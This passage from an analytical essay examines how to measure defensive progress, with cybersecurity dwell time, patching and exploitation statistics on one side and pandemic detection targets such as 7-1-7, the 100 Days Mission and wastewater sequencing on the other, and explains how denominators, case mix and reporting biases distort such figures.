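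The long decline is probably real. Healey and Jain cite separate data from Verizon and Secureworks that also show large falls, although IBM's figures show a much smaller one. None of these companies studies a random sample of intrusions. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations, so the 400 days may never have described an ordinary company. But without better detection, Mandiant's clientele would have had to change enormously for the figure to fall from 400 days to 14.

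The rise from 11 days to 14 is weak evidence that detection got worse. Mandiant attributes it largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and also went unnoticed for long periods, with a median of 122 days. Over the same year, the share of victims that discovered the intrusion themselves rose from 43 to 52 percent, which suggests that detection was improving.

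### When dwell time misleads

Ransomware groups have to announce themselves to get paid. Mandiant found that the attackers informed the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases, compared with 14 percent of all cases. Dwell time in those cases measures how long the attackers chose to wait. If a gang enters on Monday and locks the files on Friday, dwell time is four days even if the company has no ability to detect intrusions. If the gang works faster next year and locks the files on Tuesday, dwell time falls to one day, but the company is worse off. An assessor can address this by excluding cases in which the attackers revealed themselves. The long decline in Mandiant's dwell times remains after adjusting for ransomware.

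The mean detection time also changes with the mix of cases. Suppose defenders take 5 days to detect fast cases and 120 days to detect slow ones. If the share of slow cases rises from 5 to 10 percent, the mean rises from 10.75 to 16.5 days, even though defenders detect each kind as quickly as before.

Mandiant's median is steadier, but the mix of cases affects it too. Suppose fast cases are spread evenly from 0 to 20 days and slow ones all take longer. If 8 percent of cases are slow, the median is 10.9 days, and if 16 percent are slow, it is 11.9 days. Those percentages are the shares of espionage groups among the attackers Mandiant observed in 2024 and 2025. On these assumptions, the change in mix accounts for about one of the three extra days. It could account for more if detection times cluster at the short end, as they probably do. But Mandiant's percentages count groups rather than intrusions,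 so an outsider can't do the calculation properly.

Better detection can lengthen reported dwell time, because the figure covers only intrusions that somebody finds. Mandiant reports that dwell time averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that spies install on network equipment where ordinary security software doesn't run. A company that buys a new tool and finds such an intruder adds a long dwell time to the statistics. Many organizations also keep their logs for only 90 days, so investigators may not be able to tell when a long-term intruder arrived. A staged intrusion avoids both problems because the assessor knows when it began and whether anyone noticed.

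### How long defenders take to patch

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025. Its patching figures are for flaws that attackers are known to have used, as cataloged by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The first three rows below show Verizon's results for more than 13,000 organizations, as reported in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). The other rows come from Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon and counts each flaw on each machine separately.

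| Flaws in the CISA catalog | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws to fix in the typical organization | 11 | 16 |
| Median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it | 9 days | 9 days |
| Mean time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it | 32.0 days | 23.6 days |
| Share of cases still open 28 days after CISA lists the flaw | 27% | 35% |

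These figures measure different things, which is why they seem to conflict on whether patching got slower. If an organization fixes 99 laptops on day 9 and its last server on day 43, the median patch time per machine is 9 days, but the organization takes 43 days to patch the flaw fully. The longer figure matters more if an intruder can get in through the server.

Qualys's nine-day figure also leaves out machines that nobody fixed. If a company fixes 90 of 100 machines in nine days one year and 70 in nine days the next, and never fixes the rest, its median time to fix is nine days in both years. Qualys therefore also uses survival analysis, which follows every case from a starting date and reports the share still open after each week. That share rose at every milestone in 2025, after two years of improvement.

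Verizon blames the deterioration on the number of flaws, and its figures fit that explanation. The median organization had 11 listed flaws to fix in 2024 and 16 in 2025, while the share fixed fell from 38 percent to 26 percent. That works out to about 4.2 fixes in each year, though the estimate is rough because the percentages cover all the organizations together while the flaw counts are medians. Organizations seem to have fixed about as many flaws as before and fallen behind because there were more to fix. Qualys found that fixes rose by 68 percent while the number of cases rose by 78 percent, though some of that growth may reflect wider coverage in its data.

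Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that manual patching has hit a hard limit. Its best evidence is that organizations fixed only about 40 percent of cases in the first week after detection in each of four years. Verizon's suggestion, quoted by runZero, that this might be the "speed of light" for patching seems too strong. Qualys reports median times under 14 days for laptops and other user devices, where automatic patching is common, and 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's network equipment. The limit evidently depends on the equipment and on how organizations manage it.

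The starting date can distort patching figures as well. The share of cases that organizations had fixed before CISA listed the flaw fell from 16.6 percent in 2024 to 12.1 percent in 2025. That drop accounts for more than half of the 8.1-point rise in the share still open a week after listing. CISA lists a flaw only once attackers have used it. If attackers strike sooner after a patch is released, CISA can list the flaw sooner, and fewer machines will have been patched by then even if defenders work at the same speed. Measuring from the patch's release would avoid this distortion.

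An assessor of patching software also needs to know how much of the exposure comes before any patch. Qualys measures exposure by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays vulnerable. For Follina, a flaw that let attackers take over a computer through a Word document, the average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines and roughly 33,000 machine-days of exposure, some 12,000 of them in the month before disclosure. Software that fixed every machine on the day of disclosure would have prevented the other 21,000, or a little under two-thirds of the total.

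That calculation treats every day as equally dangerous. Before disclosure, only a few espionage groups were using Follina, against targets such as Tibetan organizations. Ransomware groups began using it later. For an ordinary company, the days after disclosure were probably much more dangerous than the days before, so fast patching would have removed more than two-thirds of the risk.

### A mean time to exploit of minus seven days

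Healey and Jain cite Google figures showing that the average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018. Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*, reports that it later fell from 32 days to five in 2023. Qualys gives Google's figures as minus 1 day for 2024 and minus 7 days for 2025. Kutscher takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

Attackers often exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. Of 52 well-documented flaws that Qualys examined, attackers had used 26 before disclosure and three more on the day. But a mean time from disclosure to exploitation of minus 7 days doesn't imply that attackers typically have a week's head start, because one very early attack can lower the mean a lot. Attackers had used one Windows flaw 182 days before disclosure, and in a group of 52 that flaw alone lowers the mean by 3.5 days.

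The mean time from patch to exploitation also depends on the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 20 days after it. If 60 percent of exploited flaws are zero-days, the mean is minus 4 days. If the share rises to 70 percent, the mean falls to minus 8 days, although attackers have become no faster with either kind. A separate median for each kind would show whether attackers had become faster.

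Time to exploit is based on the first known attack anywhere, by an attacker who may have no interest in most potential victims. Qualys counts a win for the attacker if that attack came before the average organization had patched, and by this standard attackers won 88 percent of the time. An organization that patched Follina a week after disclosure would have lost by more than a month, even though it may have patched long before any criminal tried to attack it. Investigators can also discover earlier uses of a flaw years later, so better investigation makes attackers look faster.

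### Counting zero-days

Counts of zero-days are also hard to interpret, because Google revises them. Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, gave Google's count for 2023 as 97. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) now put it at 100. They put the count for 2024 at 78, up from the 75 reported in SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, and the count for 2025 at 90. The 2025 count will probably grow too, so comparing it with revised figures for earlier years makes the trend look better than it is. Charrier and colleagues call 2023 the record year, but Stone and Sadowski had counted 106 for 2021, so Google must have changed either its records or its way of counting.

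People have treated both falls and rises in zero-day counts as good news. When the number dropped in 2024, Google credited safer software development, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A 2026 Aspen Digital article reports an increase from about 30 zero-days a year before 2021 to roughly 85 a year since, and treats it as a sign that attackers can no longer rely on older, cheaper flaws. Either explanation could be right for its period, but a change in the count is evidence of progress only if other evidence shows why it happened.

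The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days, and that commercial surveillance companies were definitely or probably behind 18 of those. Slow patching at hospitals is unlikely to have much effect on what these companies buy, since their customers want to spy on particular people.

### Are attackers being forced to hurry?

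To interpret such figures, Healey and Jain list the changes we should expect to see if defenders were gaining, grouped into threat, vulnerability and consequence. In the threat category, attackers should have to use harder methods and replace their tools more often, and they should lose their footholds sooner. In the vulnerability category, flaws should become less severe and harder to exploit, and the flaws that attackers use should be newer because users have patched the old ones. In the consequence category, there should be fewer incidents and smaller losses. They found progress in threat and vulnerability but little in consequence, the category closest to expected loss.

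Healey and Jain list faster exploitation as an encouraging sign. Attackers would rather use the same exploit for years, but if companies patch quickly, it soon stops working, and attackers have to use new flaws at once or buy zero-days. Healey and Jain say only that this is "perhaps" why attackers have sped up, while Aspen Digital gives the same explanation without the qualification.

The figures up to 2024 fit this explanation fairly well. Healey and Jain cite data from Cobalt, a company that tests clients' security by attacking them. Its clients' median time to fix serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024. Qualys's survival curves also improved until 2024, while time to exploit was falling.

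In 2025, patching slowed on Verizon's measure, but exploitation came even earlier. If fast patching made attackers hurry, slower patching should have let them slow down. One year isn't decisive, since attackers may have bought or developed their zero-days while patching was still improving. But fast patching also can't easily explain the fall from minus 1 to minus 7 days. It gives attackers a reason to strike before the patch comes out, but no reason to strike seven days before rather than one.

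Some individual cases also count against the explanation. Attackers used the Cisco flaw 30 days before disclosure, although the median fix took 232 days. They used a flaw in ActiveMQ, a messaging program, 15 days before disclosure, and the median fix took 530 days. Attackers didn't need to start before disclosure to beat patches that slow. They might still prefer a zero-day because defenders aren't looking for it, and these cases may not be typical, since Qualys chose its 52 flaws for the completeness of their records.

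Another 2025 result, from Verizon, is that attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Flaws overtook stolen passwords as the leading way in. Under Healey and Jain's framework, this could be progress for defenders, since attackers who can no longer log in with stolen passwords have to hack in instead. But more unpatched flaws could equally explain the rise. Mandiant's data don't show the same change in ranking, because exploits had already been the most common way into its clients' networks for five years.

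(AI probably doesn't explain much of this. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and Mandiant still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and organizational failures.)

To decide between the explanations, we would need the age of the flaws used in all attacks, not only the date of the first. If patching is driving attackers off old flaws, the share of attacks that use flaws more than a year old should be falling. CyberScoop reports Verizon's finding that attackers had used 65 percent of the more than 1,500 flaws in CISA's catalog during the previous year. The catalog has been growing since 2021, so many of those flaws must be old, and attackers haven't abandoned them. But the figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that use old flaws, because a flaw used once counts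 as much as one used ten thousand times.

Comparing types of equipment would be a better test. If patching forces attackers to hurry, time to exploit should have fallen most for laptops, which organizations patch in days, and least for network equipment, which they patch in months. If attackers have become better at writing exploits, it should have fallen for both. If faster patching was the cause, it must also have come before faster exploitation, and monthly figures would show whether it did.

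Exploit prices could also help. Faster patching should lower the price of exploits for flaws that already have a patch, because those exploits stop working sooner, and it should raise demand for zero-days. If exploits have become easier to write, prices for both kinds should fall. Healey and Jain cite evidence from Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, that zero-day prices have risen. That fits their explanation, but prices would also rise if buyers had larger budgets.

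## Timing detection and countermeasures in pandemics

The benefit of responding faster is simpler to measure in outbreaks than in cybersecurity. A natural virus doesn't spread faster when health officials work faster, whereas intruders can speed up enough to cancel the gain from faster patching. A virus can evolve into a variant that spreads faster, but that usually takes months. Infections also grow exponentially early in an outbreak, so an assessor can calculate how many infections a response one day earlier would prevent.

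### What a day is worth

If infections double every T days, detecting an outbreak d days earlier cuts the number of infections at detection to this fraction:

fraction = 1 / 2^(d/T)

If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak seven days earlier reduces the number of infections at detection to 1 / 2^(7/3), or about one fifth, of what it would have been. Officials who would have found the outbreak at 10,000 infections find it at about 2,000. Detecting it one day earlier reduces the number by about 21 percent. If infections double every two weeks, detecting the outbreak seven days earlier reduces the number by only 29 percent.

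The number of infections averted depends on what happens after detection. Suppose control measures begin two weeks later and stop the spread at once. By then the 10,000 infections would have grown to about 254,000, and the 2,000 to about 50,000. Detecting the outbreak a week earlier therefore averts about 200,000 infections, although the difference at detection was only 8,000. Starting control measures a week sooner after detection would have had the same effect.

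Earlier detection prevents no infections unless it leads to an earlier response. If a laboratory raises the alarm on day 20 instead of day 27, but the ministry waits until day 41 to act either way, the same number of people catch the disease. The formula also stops working once people change their behavior or become immune. It gives reasonable estimates over a few weeks, but over several months it predicts more infections than there are people.

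### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target, introduced in 2021, gives health officials seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible public health authority, and seven more days to complete seven early response actions. These include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients and setting up coordination.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 public health events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

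| Part of the target | Median time | Events that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 6 days | 54% |
| Notification within 1 day | 0 days | 71% |
| Early response within 7 days | 8 days | 49% |
| All three | | 27% |

Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral hemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met the whole target, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles, met it. Five of those ten took a month or more to complete the early response.

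The study also recorded what caused the delays. The most common obstacle to detection, accounting for 12 of the 41, was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. Slow laboratory confirmation accounted for four. A faster test would do little if health workers don't think to order it. Bochner and colleagues also cite a Nigerian fund for early outbreak investigations that cut the median time to respond from six days to two. If infections double every three days, responding four days sooner would mean 60 percent fewer infections when the response begins.

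More recent results look better. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Half of them met the whole target. Officials detected 85 percent of the events on time, reported 73 percent to the authorities on time and responded to 83 percent on time. In South Sudan, 44 percent of 18 outbreaks met the whole target, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*.

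Thailand assessed every event that met its national criteria, while the five countries in the earlier study picked events that represented their main risks and had usable records. These percentages therefore don't show that Thailand is nearly twice as good as those countries. Thailand's total also hides differences between settings, since none of its events in hotels met the target.

A pass mark can also rank outbreaks in the wrong order. Suppose officials detect one outbreak after eight days, report it the same day and complete the response a day later. This outbreak fails because detection took a day too long. Another outbreak passes after taking seven days to detect, one to report and seven to complete the response. If infections double every three days, they grow 8-fold over the first outbreak's nine days and 32-fold over the second's fifteen. Assessors should report the total number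 of days as well as the share of outbreaks that passed.

### A vaccine in 100 days

Officials can meet the 7-1-7 target and still have no test, drug or vaccine for a new disease. The 100 Days Mission aims to provide all three within 100 days after a pandemic threat is identified. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) defines success as an approved, accurate rapid test for use at the point of care, a first treatment with emergency authorization, and a vaccine with emergency authorization that is ready for production at scale.

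The COVID-19 vaccine took more than three times as long. The virus's genome became public on January 11, 2020, and the first vaccination outside a trial took place on December 8, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). That is 332 days, or 313 if counted from January 30, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency.

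Regulators can quickly authorize a treatment that doesn't work. The United States authorized hydroxychloroquine for emergency use against COVID-19 on March 28, 2020, 77 days after the virus's genome was published, and withdrew the authorization in June because the drug was unlikely to work. Someone who looked only at the authorization date could have counted the treatment goal as met.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many lives a 100-day vaccine would have saved. They fitted a model of infection and vaccination to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then simulated vaccination starting on April 20, 2020, 100 days after the release of the genome and 232 days earlier than in reality. They left each country's campaign otherwise unchanged. The table gives the deaths averted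 by the end of 2021, in millions.

| Restrictions such as school closures | Actual pace of vaccination | More manufacturing and better delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in reality | 8.33 | 11.01 |
| Lifted gradually after most older people are vaccinated, schools first | 7.12 | 10.30 |
| Lifted within two months of reaching a vaccination target | 5.76 | 9.20 |

The headline estimate is 8.33 million deaths averted, or 57 percent of excess deaths in the period. Its 95 percent interval, 7.70 to 8.68 million, doesn't include uncertainty about the scenario. If governments lift restrictions earlier, the estimate falls to 5.76 million, far below that interval. This scenario seems more realistic, since governments would hardly have kept schools closed for as long with most people vaccinated. The average country would also have spent about 70 fewer days under restrictions, a benefit that the count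 of deaths averted leaves out.

The model also assumes that people start getting vaccinated on day 100, whereas the Mission only requires a vaccine to be ready for production at scale by then. Spread evenly over the 232 days, the 8.33 million deaths come to about 36,000 a day, so if filling the first vials took another 60 days, roughly 2 million fewer lives would be saved. Deaths came in waves, so the true number could be much lower or higher. Earlier vaccination might also have changed which variants evolved, as Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge. Part of their funding came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which first proposed the Mission, although they say they had full freedom in designing the study.

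In its latest progress report, from January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". In the 2024 fiscal year, research funding fell by 18 percent for COVID-19 and by 29 percent for the other priority diseases. Only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous scorecard. Funding for technologies that could be adapted to many diseases rose by 21 percent, but in August 2025 the US government canceled 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines.

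The scorecard covers money, approved products and candidates in trials, but not development time, so a reader can't tell whether a vaccine for a new virus would now take 150 days or 300. According to the report, systems for rapid activation remain under-tested. A timed rehearsal, from the release of a genome to the first usable batch, would measure the Mission's progress more directly.

### Assessing an alarm before the outbreak

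A health ministry has to decide whether to buy a detection system before a pandemic has tested it. One option is metagenomic sequencing of wastewater, in which a laboratory reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sewage sample and software searches them for viruses. In principle, it can find a virus that nobody has seen before. Assessors estimate what share of people the virus will have infected by the system's first alarm, how much the system costs, and how often it gives false alarms.

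Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated the first two by comparing sequencing data from earlier studies with local infection rates. Their results fit a simple formula:

c = K / (n × b)

Here c is the share of people infected by the time of the alarm, K is how many fragments of the virus must be read to trigger the alarm, and n is the number of fragments from all sources that the laboratory reads each week. b is the fraction of fragments that come from the virus, divided by the share of people infected that week.

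In data from northern California, about one genetic fragment in 4 million came from the COVID-19 virus when 1 percent of people caught it in a week. At that rate, a laboratory would have to read about 430 million fragments a week to collect 100 viral ones by the time 1 percent of people had caught the virus. In data from Ohio, the virus made up a much smaller share of the fragments, and the laboratory would have to read 260 billion a week.

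Reading twice as many fragments halves c, which brings the alarm forward by one doubling time. At a three-day doubling time, raising the alarm at 0.01 percent infected instead of 1 percent takes a hundred times as much sequencing and gains about 20 days. The table shows Grimm and colleagues' estimates of the yearly cost at one site, assuming 100 fragments trigger the alarm.

| Virus and method | Data from | Alarm at 1% infected | Alarm at 0.01% infected |
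|---|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus | Northern California | $86,800 | $144,000 |
| Like norovirus | Southern California | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Like norovirus | Ohio | $141,000 | $5.91 million |
| Like COVID-19 | Northern California | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Like COVID-19 | Southern California | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Like COVID-19 | Ohio | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |
| Like COVID-19, with enrichment | Northern California | $69,100 | $69,100 |
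| Like COVID-19, with enrichment | Southern California | $101,000 | $287,000 |

Norovirus, a stomach bug, is cheaper to find because infected people shed so much of it into sewage. Enrichment uses chemical probes to pick out a chosen set of viruses, called a panel, before sequencing. It cuts the cost of the earlier alarm by a factor of more than 25, but the saving applies to viruses on the panel. A panel designed in 2019 wouldn't have included the virus that causes COVID-19. Norovirus was not on the panel used in the two studies, and its share of fragments fell 5-fold in one and rose 25-fold in the other.

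The differences between places probably reflect sewers and laboratory methods as well as real limits of the technology. Results can also vary from week to week within one city. In *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*, researchers released known amounts of a harmless stand-in bacterium into sewers on two days a week apart, and the system was three to four times as sensitive on the second day. If infections double every three days, that difference would shift detection by five or six days.

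Estimates also change as assessors improve their inputs. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a project that develops early warning systems for new pathogens, runs a public simulator that estimates the share of people infected by the time of the first alarm. According to *Updating the NAO Simulator*, a revision raised the median estimate from 0.48 to 1.2 percent for a virus like COVID-19 with one very large sequencing run a week, a delay of about four days. In the worst tenth of simulations, the share is at least 6.5 percent.

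A simulator is more useful for comparing systems on the same budget. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* compares weekly wastewater sequencing with daily sequencing of nasal swabs, at about $1 million a year each. The wastewater budget goes mostly to sequencing and the swab budget mostly to collecting swabs, so cheaper sequencing would help the wastewater system more. The Observatory warns that some of the simulator's inputs are "pretty rough".

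These are all shares of the people whose sewage the system samples. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes CASPER, a network that collected samples from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4 percent of the US population. An outbreak that starts elsewhere has to reach one of those places before the network can detect it, and c doesn't include that delay.

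Assessors can count false alarms without waiting for an outbreak. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* reports that a program searching for signs of engineering raised 14 alerts in 35 billion pairs of fragments. Reviewers could quickly dismiss 13 of them, and the other was a known laboratory sequence. At that rate, a system reading 20 billion pairs a week would raise about eight alerts a week. One analyst could handle these if each took an hour, but a health ministry couldn't hold an emergency meeting for each one. The assessor should therefore record how many hours each alert takes and how many alerts reach officials.

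Raising the alarm threshold, K, would reduce false alarms from stray fragments but also delay real ones. By the formula, doubling K delays the alarm by one doubling time.

A system that never raises a false alarm may be missing everything, so assessors also need to test it on samples known to contain what it should detect. In *Testing genetic engineering detection with spike-ins*, the team added three kinds of modified viral particles to municipal wastewater, and the system flagged all three. This shows that the whole process can work, but it doesn't establish a detection rate, because a system that catches only half of such samples would still catch all three one time in eight.

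### When the clock starts, and what it leaves out

Nobody sees an outbreak begin, so officials work out the starting date afterward. For a disease that doesn't normally occur in a country, the 7-1-7 clock starts when the first known patient, or an earlier case linked to that patient, first had symptoms. *Implementation of early warning, alert and response* uses this rule for a 2023 outbreak of Marburg virus in Tanzania. If investigators traced a linked patient who fell ill ten days earlier, the measured detection time would grow by ten days, even though detection had been no slower. Health services that investigate thoroughly can therefore look slower than those that don't.

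For diseases that are always present, an outbreak counts as starting when cases rise above the usual level by an amount set in advance. A country that sets a higher threshold records a later start, so it appears to detect outbreaks faster. This may help explain how Thailand's median detection time could be zero days.

The first known patient can also appear long after the virus does. New York discovered a polio outbreak in 2022 when a young adult went to the hospital with paralysis. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* assumes that the virus paralyzes one in every 2,000 unvaccinated people it infects. On that assumption, anywhere from 100 to 6,000 people could easily be infected before the first case of paralysis. Doctors could have met the target for detection by diagnosing the patient on the first day of symptoms, even if a thousand people were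 already infected. Wastewater sampling could find such an outbreak weeks earlier, but its timing score might be worse if the samples led officials to date the start of the outbreak earlier.

As with dwell time, the figures cover only the outbreaks that somebody finds. Suppose a country has 100 outbreaks a year, finds 60 of them within a week and misses the rest. Every outbreak on record then meets the detection target. If new clinics find 20 of the missing outbreaks after two months, the success rate falls to 75 percent, even though the country now detects more outbreaks. Missing dates cause a similar problem. South Sudan had usable dates for only 9 of 25 outbreaks before it adopted 7-1-7, and for all nine outbreaks afterward. If officials kept better records of the outbreaks they handled well, a comparison of the two periods would understate any improvement.

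A fast response doesn't guarantee that there will be enough supplies or that people will use them. Several of the seven early actions only require officials to start something, so a district with 50 doses of vaccine for 100,000 people could complete them all on time. Bochner and colleagues say that the target doesn't cover developing or producing countermeasures. They also leave it to later research to determine whether outbreaks that meet the target cause less illness and death.

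COVID-19 vaccines arrived sooner than almost anyone expected, yet more than 90 countries missed the World Health Organization's goal of vaccinating 40 percent of their people by the end of 2021. In the model, lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the 8.33 million deaths averted, and high-income countries for only 1.33 million. Rich countries had already vaccinated enough people to prevent most of the deaths that a vaccine could have. An assessor of a faster vaccine therefore needs to estimate the date of the first dose, how many people will get the vaccine each month, and where they live.

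Finally, natural outbreaks are an imperfect guide to deliberate releases, because an attacker could choose conditions that slow detection. A system would probably perform worse against such an attacker than its record against influenza and measles suggests. Deliberate releases are too rare to provide a comparable record, and trials of whether AI helps laboratory novices measure who could attempt a release, not how soon anyone would notice it. As with computer intrusions, staged tests can provide some of the missing evidence, and they are most informative when the people running the system don't know about them.

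## Counting attacks and successes

Faster detection and patching should reduce the number of successful attacks, which an assessor can try to count directly. An attempt is one effort to reach a stated goal, such as locking a hospital's records, and a success is an attempt that reaches it. Exposure is how much there is to attack, such as the number of hospitals multiplied by the number of years. If 200 hospitals face 1,000 attempts in a year and 20 succeed, the success rate is 2 percent per attempt and one success per ten hospitals that year.

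A lower success rate per attempt doesn't help defenders if attempts increase enough to offset it, and even a tiny rate can include a disastrous attack. One large business told the UK government's 2025/2026 survey that it blocks over 1,000 phishing attempts (deceptive messages) a week. If one a year got through, the success rate would be only about 1 in 52,000, even if that message led to the company's bank account being emptied.

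Published figures often mix attempts with successes. In the same survey, 43 percent of businesses had identified a "breach or attack" in the past year, but only 19 percent of those, or about 8 percent of all businesses, reported a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files. One kind of attack can also dominate a total. The survey estimates that British businesses suffered 5.19 million cybercrimes in a year, of which only about 70,000 involved anything other than phishing. A technology that ended all hacking and ransomware would cut this total by little more than 1 percent.

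### Dividing by the size of the internet

Cybercrime statistics are usually plain counts. Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, objected that the internet was growing so fast that counts would rise even if each user became safer. He divided 13 measures of insecurity by measures of the internet's size, such as its number of users, number of websites and contribution to the economy. Between 2008 and 2014, for example, the number of new software flaws found each year rose by 18 percent, but the number per million internet users fell by 37 percent.

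The choice of denominator can decide which way the trend goes. The table shows new flaws in web browsers, using Jardine's totals.

| New browser flaws | 2008 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 232 | 639 | +175% |
| Per million internet users | 0.15 | 0.22 | +47% |
| Per billion Google searches | 0.36 | 0.31 | −16% |
| Per million websites | 1.35 | 0.66 | −51% |

Jardine considers searches the most accurate denominator here and concludes that the situation improved. Someone who preferred users would conclude that it got worse.

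In all 13 cases, Jardine found that the adjusted figures looked better than the unadjusted ones. This was bound to happen, because dividing by a growing number always makes a rise smaller or a fall larger. So the 13 results don't independently confirm that cyberspace is safer than people think. Each has to be judged by whether its denominator makes sense.

Dividing by the number of users makes sense for hijacked computers, because the result is roughly a user's risk of having one. The number of hijacked computers fell from 9.4 million to 1.9 million, and the number per million users fell from about 6,000 to 650. Dividing by users makes less sense for software flaws, because a flaw in a popular browser threatens everyone who uses it, and new users don't make it less dangerous to existing ones. Jardine says he would rather have divided by the number of programs in use, but nobody knows that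 number.

Dividing by money or data can also mislead. Jardine reports that the average cost of a stolen record to a US company was $202 in 2008 and $201 in 2013, but that it fell by 15 percent relative to the size of the internet economy. This average is already a cost per record, and a company that loses a million records doesn't pay less because other companies sell more online. Dividing total losses by total online sales would be reasonable. Attacks per gigabyte of internet traffic fell by 41 percent between 2012 and 2014, but Jardine acknowledges that streaming video inflates traffic. If a family starts watching films online, its attacks per gigabyte fall even though its risk is the same.

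Some trends look bad whichever of these denominators is used. Recorded web attacks rose from 24 million in 2008 to 1.4 billion in 2014. Even per million users, they rose about 32-fold.

The current UK survey also contains a reversal. The share of all businesses that experienced phishing fell from 42 percent in 2023/2024 to 38 percent in 2025/2026. But among businesses that identified any breach or attack, the share that experienced only phishing rose from 45 to 51 percent in the last year. A newspaper could cite the first pair of figures to report that phishing is declining and the second to report that it is becoming more dominant.

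The choice of denominator also changes how large businesses compare with tiny ones in this survey. About 69 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees identified a breach or attack, compared with 42 percent of those with fewer than ten. But for every 1,000 employees, fewer than 3 large businesses were affected, compared with at least 46 tiny ones. A manager assessing her own company's risk needs the figure per business, whereas a ministry trying to protect the most jobs might prefer the figure per employee. Either is defensible if the assessor chooses it before looking at the results.

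### When weak attackers give up

Even a well-chosen success rate can rise when defense improves. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 10 percent of the time. Then a new defense leads the weaker attackers to give up, and the remaining 200 attempts succeed 20 percent of the time. The success rate has doubled, but the number of successes has fallen from 100 to 40.

The defense may even have worked against every kind of attacker.

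| | Attempts before | Successes before | Attempts after | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 200 | 60 (30%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 800 | 40 (5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |

Skilled attackers now succeed a third less often. The overall success rate rises only because skilled attackers now make all the attempts, up from a fifth. War records have much the same bias because commanders choose which battles to fight.

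Counting successes solves this problem but can overstate the benefit. If a skilled attacker does $1 million of damage per success and an unskilled one $100,000, losses fall from $64 million to $40 million. That is a reduction of 38 percent, although successes fell by 60 percent. (It also assumes that the unskilled attackers really quit instead of moving to other targets.)

An assessor who can sort attackers by skill should compare each group's success rate before and after the new defense. The unskilled attackers didn't try to get past the new defense, so nobody can observe how they would have done, but a red team limited to their tools could estimate it.

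### Attacks that go unrecorded

All these calculations require a count of attacks, but many attacks go uncounted because victims don't notice or don't report them. In the UK survey, only 40 percent of affected businesses had reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the organization, so official records built from such reports would miss most of these breaches.

Better detection has the opposite effect, since it records attacks that would previously have gone unnoticed. Suppose a company suffers 50 intrusions a year and notices 10. It then buys a program that deters some intruders and detects most of the rest, so it suffers 40 intrusions and notices 36. Recorded intrusions have more than tripled, even though actual intrusions have fallen by a fifth. Large British organizations told the survey's interviewers that phishing was increasing, but the survey team couldn't tell whether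 attacks had increased or software had just become better at spotting them.

Staged intrusions can correct for this. If a red team finds that the company noticed 20 percent of intrusions before it bought the program and 90 percent afterward, dividing the recorded figures by those percentages gives the true numbers of intrusions, 50 and 40. The correction works only if real intruders are about as easy to notice as the red team.

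Reporting laws can produce a similar jump. US listed companies have had to disclose material cyber incidents since late 2023, and the European Union's NIS2 directive requires companies in important sectors to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A 2022 US law required the cybersecurity agency CISA to write rules under which critical infrastructure companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Suppose companies in some industry report 40 of 100 incidents before such a rule takes effect, and 54 of 60 afterward. The official count rises by 35 percent even though incidents fell by 40 percent.

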